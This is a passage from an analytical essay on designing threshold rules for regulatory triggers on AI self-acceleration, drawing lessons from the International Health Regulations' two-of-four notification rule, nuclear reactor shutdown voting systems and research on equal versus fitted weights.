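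Nearly two thirds of the offices (64%) broke the two-of-four rule at least once, affecting 15% of all assessments. This seems to have helped, because if every office had applied the rule strictly to its own answers, the median office would have cleared only one of the four harmless events, and the offices would not have caught significantly more of the notifiable ones. Vague questions make it easy to reach two yes answers, and the officials partly corrected for that. An AI company that was free to override its rule could also remove false alarms, but it would have an interest in removing correct ones too.

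### The rule applied to 175 past events

Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012). An investigator answered the four questions for 175 past disease events, using only what people knew at the time, and applied the two-out-of-four rule strictly. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

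| | Of international concern | Not of international concern |
|---|---|---|
| At least two yeses | 44 | 80 |
| Fewer than two | 2 | 49 |

The rule had a hit rate of 96% and a false alarm rate of 62%. An alarm raised the probability that an event was of international concern only from 26% to 35%, while no alarm lowered it to 4%, so the rule is much better at ruling events out than at confirming them.

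Edelstein and colleagues consider this acceptable as long as governments send few notifications, because missing a dangerous outbreak is much worse than checking a harmless one. The loose rule for extra AI reporting in the earlier example rested on the same argument and had a lower false alarm rate (43%).

The rule gives all four answers the same weight, but they were not equally reliable. The investigator's answer matched the experts' later verdict in 50% of events on seriousness (no better than a coin toss), 58% on unusualness, 81% on international spread and 96% on travel or trade restrictions. The last figure may overstate reliability, since anyone who always answered "no" would score highly if restrictions were rare.

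The study is partly circular, because the experts' verdict was itself a two-of-four count of much the same statements. It therefore measures how well someone can predict the four answers. It can't show that these are the right questions or that two is the right number. A test of an AI trigger would have the same flaw if assessors later decided whether self-acceleration had been real by counting the same signals.

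### Late reports and the 2024 amendments

A sensitive rule does little good if officials hesitate to report. Anema, Druyts and colleagues surveyed 133 national offices for *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (2012). About 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO. When asked about contacting WHO early, 28% worried about unnecessary media attention and 18% about unnecessary travel or trade restrictions. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, one of the few officials who admitted deciding not to notify cited "maybe fear of its impact". According to *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, local delays at the start of COVID-19 set back the global response by several weeks.

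The amendments to the Regulations that countries agreed on in June 2024 did not change the two-of-four rule. WHO describes the amended text as current since September 19, 2025, although it does not bind countries that rejected the changes. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) keeps the same four diseases on the always-notifiable list and shows no change to the four questions. British guidance updated in September 2025, *International Health Regulations 2005*, still has officials assess other events with Annex 2.

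The new text explicitly requires officials to apply the four questions to clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause. It also says that a government that knows too little to answer the questions "should" keep WHO advised, where the old text said "may".

The amendments also add a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", which has an all-of rule. An international emergency caused by a communicable disease qualifies only if the disease spreads widely across countries, exceeds what their health systems can handle, causes substantial social or economic disruption, and requires rapid international action. For each of the first three conditions, a high risk is enough. Like the word "expect" in Anthropic's threshold, this wording avoids much of the delay in the famine rule.

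### Why reactors need two votes

*Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the shutdown system in reactors built by Combustion Engineering. Each of the system's four channels has its own sensors and compares their readings with fixed limits. If the same quantity reaches its limit in two channels, the system cuts the power that holds up the control rods. The rods then fall into the core and stop the chain reaction.

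The manual explains the reason for using four channels. With only one channel, a sensor stuck at a normal reading would prevent a necessary shutdown. With two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down, one faulty sensor can cause a needless shutdown. A two-of-three rule solves both problems, since one faulty channel can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. But to test one of the three channels, engineers set it to signal shutdown, so a signal from either of the other two is then enough to shut the reactor down. A fourth channel lets them take one out of service and still have a two-of-three rule.

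A calculation with invented rates shows why designers would not choose one or four votes. Suppose each channel misses 1% of real emergencies and gives a false alarm in 1% of the periods without one, and that faults in different channels are independent. The k-of-n formula gives these results:

| Votes needed | Failure to shut down in an emergency | Needless shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 25 |
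| Two of four | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Three of four | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Four of four | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 million |
| Two of three (one channel out of service) | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |

If shutdown required a signal from all four sensors, one stuck sensor could block it. A two-of-four rule still works with two sensors stuck, whereas a three-of-four rule tolerates only one stuck sensor but is less likely to be triggered by false alarms. Two-of-four is better for a reactor because a failed shutdown is far worse than a needless one.

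### A channel out of service

Reactors handle a missing channel in two ways, depending on why it is missing. Operators bypass a channel for maintenance, which leaves a two-of-three rule. Plants keep only one bypass key for each type of reading, so nobody can bypass two of its channels at once. If a channel loses its power supply, the affected circuits count it as a vote for shutdown, and only one more vote is needed to shut the reactor down. If the whole system loses power, the reactor shuts down.

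The limit of one bypass at a time would also suit AI triggers. If a regulator gives a company time to rebuild one measurement, it could refuse to excuse a second missing measurement during that time.

In the 1980s, the NRC and the owners of reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox disagreed about how long a broken channel could be bypassed. The NRC wanted a limit of 48 hours, after which operators would have to set the channel to count as a vote for shutdown. The owners wanted no limit. Enzinna, Levinson and Swanson (1989), in *Justification for Increasing the Reactor Trip System On-Line Test Intervals*, made the owners' case with figures for two plants, Davis-Besse and Oconee.

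| | Broken channel bypassed (two of three) | Broken channel votes for shutdown (one of three) |
|---|---|---|
| Needless shutdowns per reactor-year | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Failures to shut down, Davis-Besse | 3 in 100 million | 0.9 in 100 million |
| Failures to shut down, Oconee | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Yearly risk of a core melt, Davis-Besse | 1.1 in 10 million | 2.7 in 10 million |
| Yearly risk of a core melt, Oconee | 3.1 in 10 million | 4.7 in 10 million |

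The last two rows combine both kinds of error. A needless shutdown disturbs the plant and so carries a small risk of a core melt, which Enzinna and colleagues estimated at 3.7 per 10 million shutdowns. This gave them a common unit for misses and false alarms, which AI regulators don't have.

By these figures, if Davis-Besse needed one real shutdown a year, a failed shutdown would be about 540,000 times as dangerous as a needless one. The one-of-three rule is still worse, because it prevents so few failures. Even when a miss is extremely dangerous, a looser rule is worth having only if it catches enough additional cases. The hospital override had the same problem.

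The owners had a stake in the result, and the figure of 0.73 is partly an extrapolation. Of that figure, 0.23 comes from only five recorded faults at four reactors. The rest is based on the assumption that accidental shutdowns rise in proportion to how often staff handle the equipment.

Tests of the system also cause false alarms. Enzinna and colleagues predicted that testing the instruments every six months instead of every month would reduce needless shutdowns from 0.50 to 0.29 a year. In *Issue 112*, on changes to testing and repair times at Westinghouse reactors, the NRC expected the changes to reduce needless shutdowns but make the shutdown system slightly less available.

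### Faults that voting cannot remove

The calculation with invented rates assumed independent faults, but real channels contain identical parts that can fail together. The NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* uses operating data from 1984 to 1998 to estimate that the automatic system would fail in about 7 of every million emergencies. It attributes about 99% of that risk to common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components. The NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* estimates about 22 failures per million, with 95% of the risk coming from common-cause failures.

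Most of these shared failures occur after the vote, in parts such as relays, circuit breakers and the cards that drive them. But in the main Westinghouse design, about 19% of the total risk comes from shared failures in the channels, among the devices that process readings and compare them with the limits.

Even rare shared faults make the system much less reliable. If one in twenty of each channel's misses in the invented example also affected the other three channels, the two-of-four system would fail in about 1 in 2,000 emergencies instead of 1 in 250,000, and adding more channels of the same kind would barely reduce that rate.

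A different kind of protection does help. In the Westinghouse design, letting an operator shut down the reactor by hand reduces the risk of failure by about 75%, mainly because the manual signal bypasses the driver cards. The Calvert Cliffs plant added a second automatic system with its own pressure sensors and a separate way of cutting power to the rods. For AI triggers, signals that all come from one company's records resemble channels with identical parts, so an outside measurement is worth more than another internal one of similar quality.

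### Counting unlike evidence

Four pressure sensors should all give the same reading, so if one disagrees with the other three, it is probably broken, and voting corrects for the fault. The health questions cover different things. An outbreak can be serious without being unusual, so a yes to one question and a no to the other can both be correct, and counting the yes answers loses track of which questions they belong to.

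Like the health questions, AI signals measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, a company may have high coding capability but no research speed-up because its agents are good at programming and poor at choosing experiments. Outvoting the speed-up signal in that case would not correct an error.

The NRC manual describes a way to keep the two problems apart. High pressure in the containment building on one channel and low steam pressure on another do not add up to two votes. The system takes a separate two-of-four vote on each quantity, and any one quantity that wins its vote shuts down the reactor. It is an any-of rule made up of two-of-four rules. (Babcock & Wilcox reactors do let votes on different quantities combine.)

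An AI trigger could also have two levels. Three teams could measure task length, each using a different set of tasks, and the coding signal would pass if at least two found task length above the threshold. A separate rule would then combine the coding signal with speed-up and agent compute share. The vote would protect against a fluke in one team's measurement, but if all three sets of tasks were tidier than real research, the teams would agree on a misleading answer.

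Simply counting different signals can give very poor results when one is much better than the rest. Suppose a trigger uses four independent signals and the prior is 5%. One signal is strong, with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. The other three are weak, each with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.4.

| Signals that fire | Two-of-four rule | Probability of self-acceleration |
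|---|---|---|
| Two weak signals | Fires | 0.8% |
| The strong signal alone | Does not fire | 22% |

The count triggers an alarm in the less worrying case but not in the more worrying one. Overall, it has a hit rate of 0.91 and a false alarm rate of 0.37. The strong signal alone would have had nearly the same hit rate with about one seventh as many false alarms, so the designer should have left out the weak signals.

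### When a count is safer than weights

Weights would fix that example, but only if the designer knew which signal was strong. Wrong weights can be as harmful as a careless count. Suppose all four signals are equally good, with hit rates of 0.8 and false alarm rates of 0.1. A two-of-four count has a hit rate of 0.97 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. A committee that trusts research speed-up most might give it a weight of 0.7, give the others 0.1 each, and fire the trigger at a total of 0.5. Speed-up alone would decide every case, so the trigger would have a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, both worse than with the two-of-four count.

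Weights based on a few cases are no safer. If regulators had five confirmed cases of self-acceleration, each of these signals would have a 33% chance of having caught all five, and the chance that at least one of the four had done so would be 80%. Chair and Varshney's formula gives infinite weight to a signal that has never missed, so the trigger could not fire without that signal. The trigger would then miss at least 20% of later cases, because the signal's perfect record was luck and it actually misses 20% of cases.

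The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the general argument for equal weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Dawes compared predictions that added up standardised scores with predictions that used statistically fitted weights, and measured how well each correlated with the outcome in new cases. Equal weights did slightly better at predicting the grades of 90 graduate students (0.60 against 0.57), but fitted weights did better at distinguishing neurosis from psychosis in 861 patients (0.46 against 0.34). This fits the usual explanation that good weights need many cases, and AI regulators have no confirmed cases.

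Dawes's result supports an equally weighted index more directly than it supports a yes/no count, because an index keeps the size of each reading. Both work only if the designer has chosen relevant signals and knows which direction of change points to self-acceleration. Agent compute share may not meet the second condition, because it can fall after an efficiency gain even as agents do more of the research. A regulator should adjust it for efficiency before counting it, for example by measuring how much research work the agents complete as well as how many chips they use.
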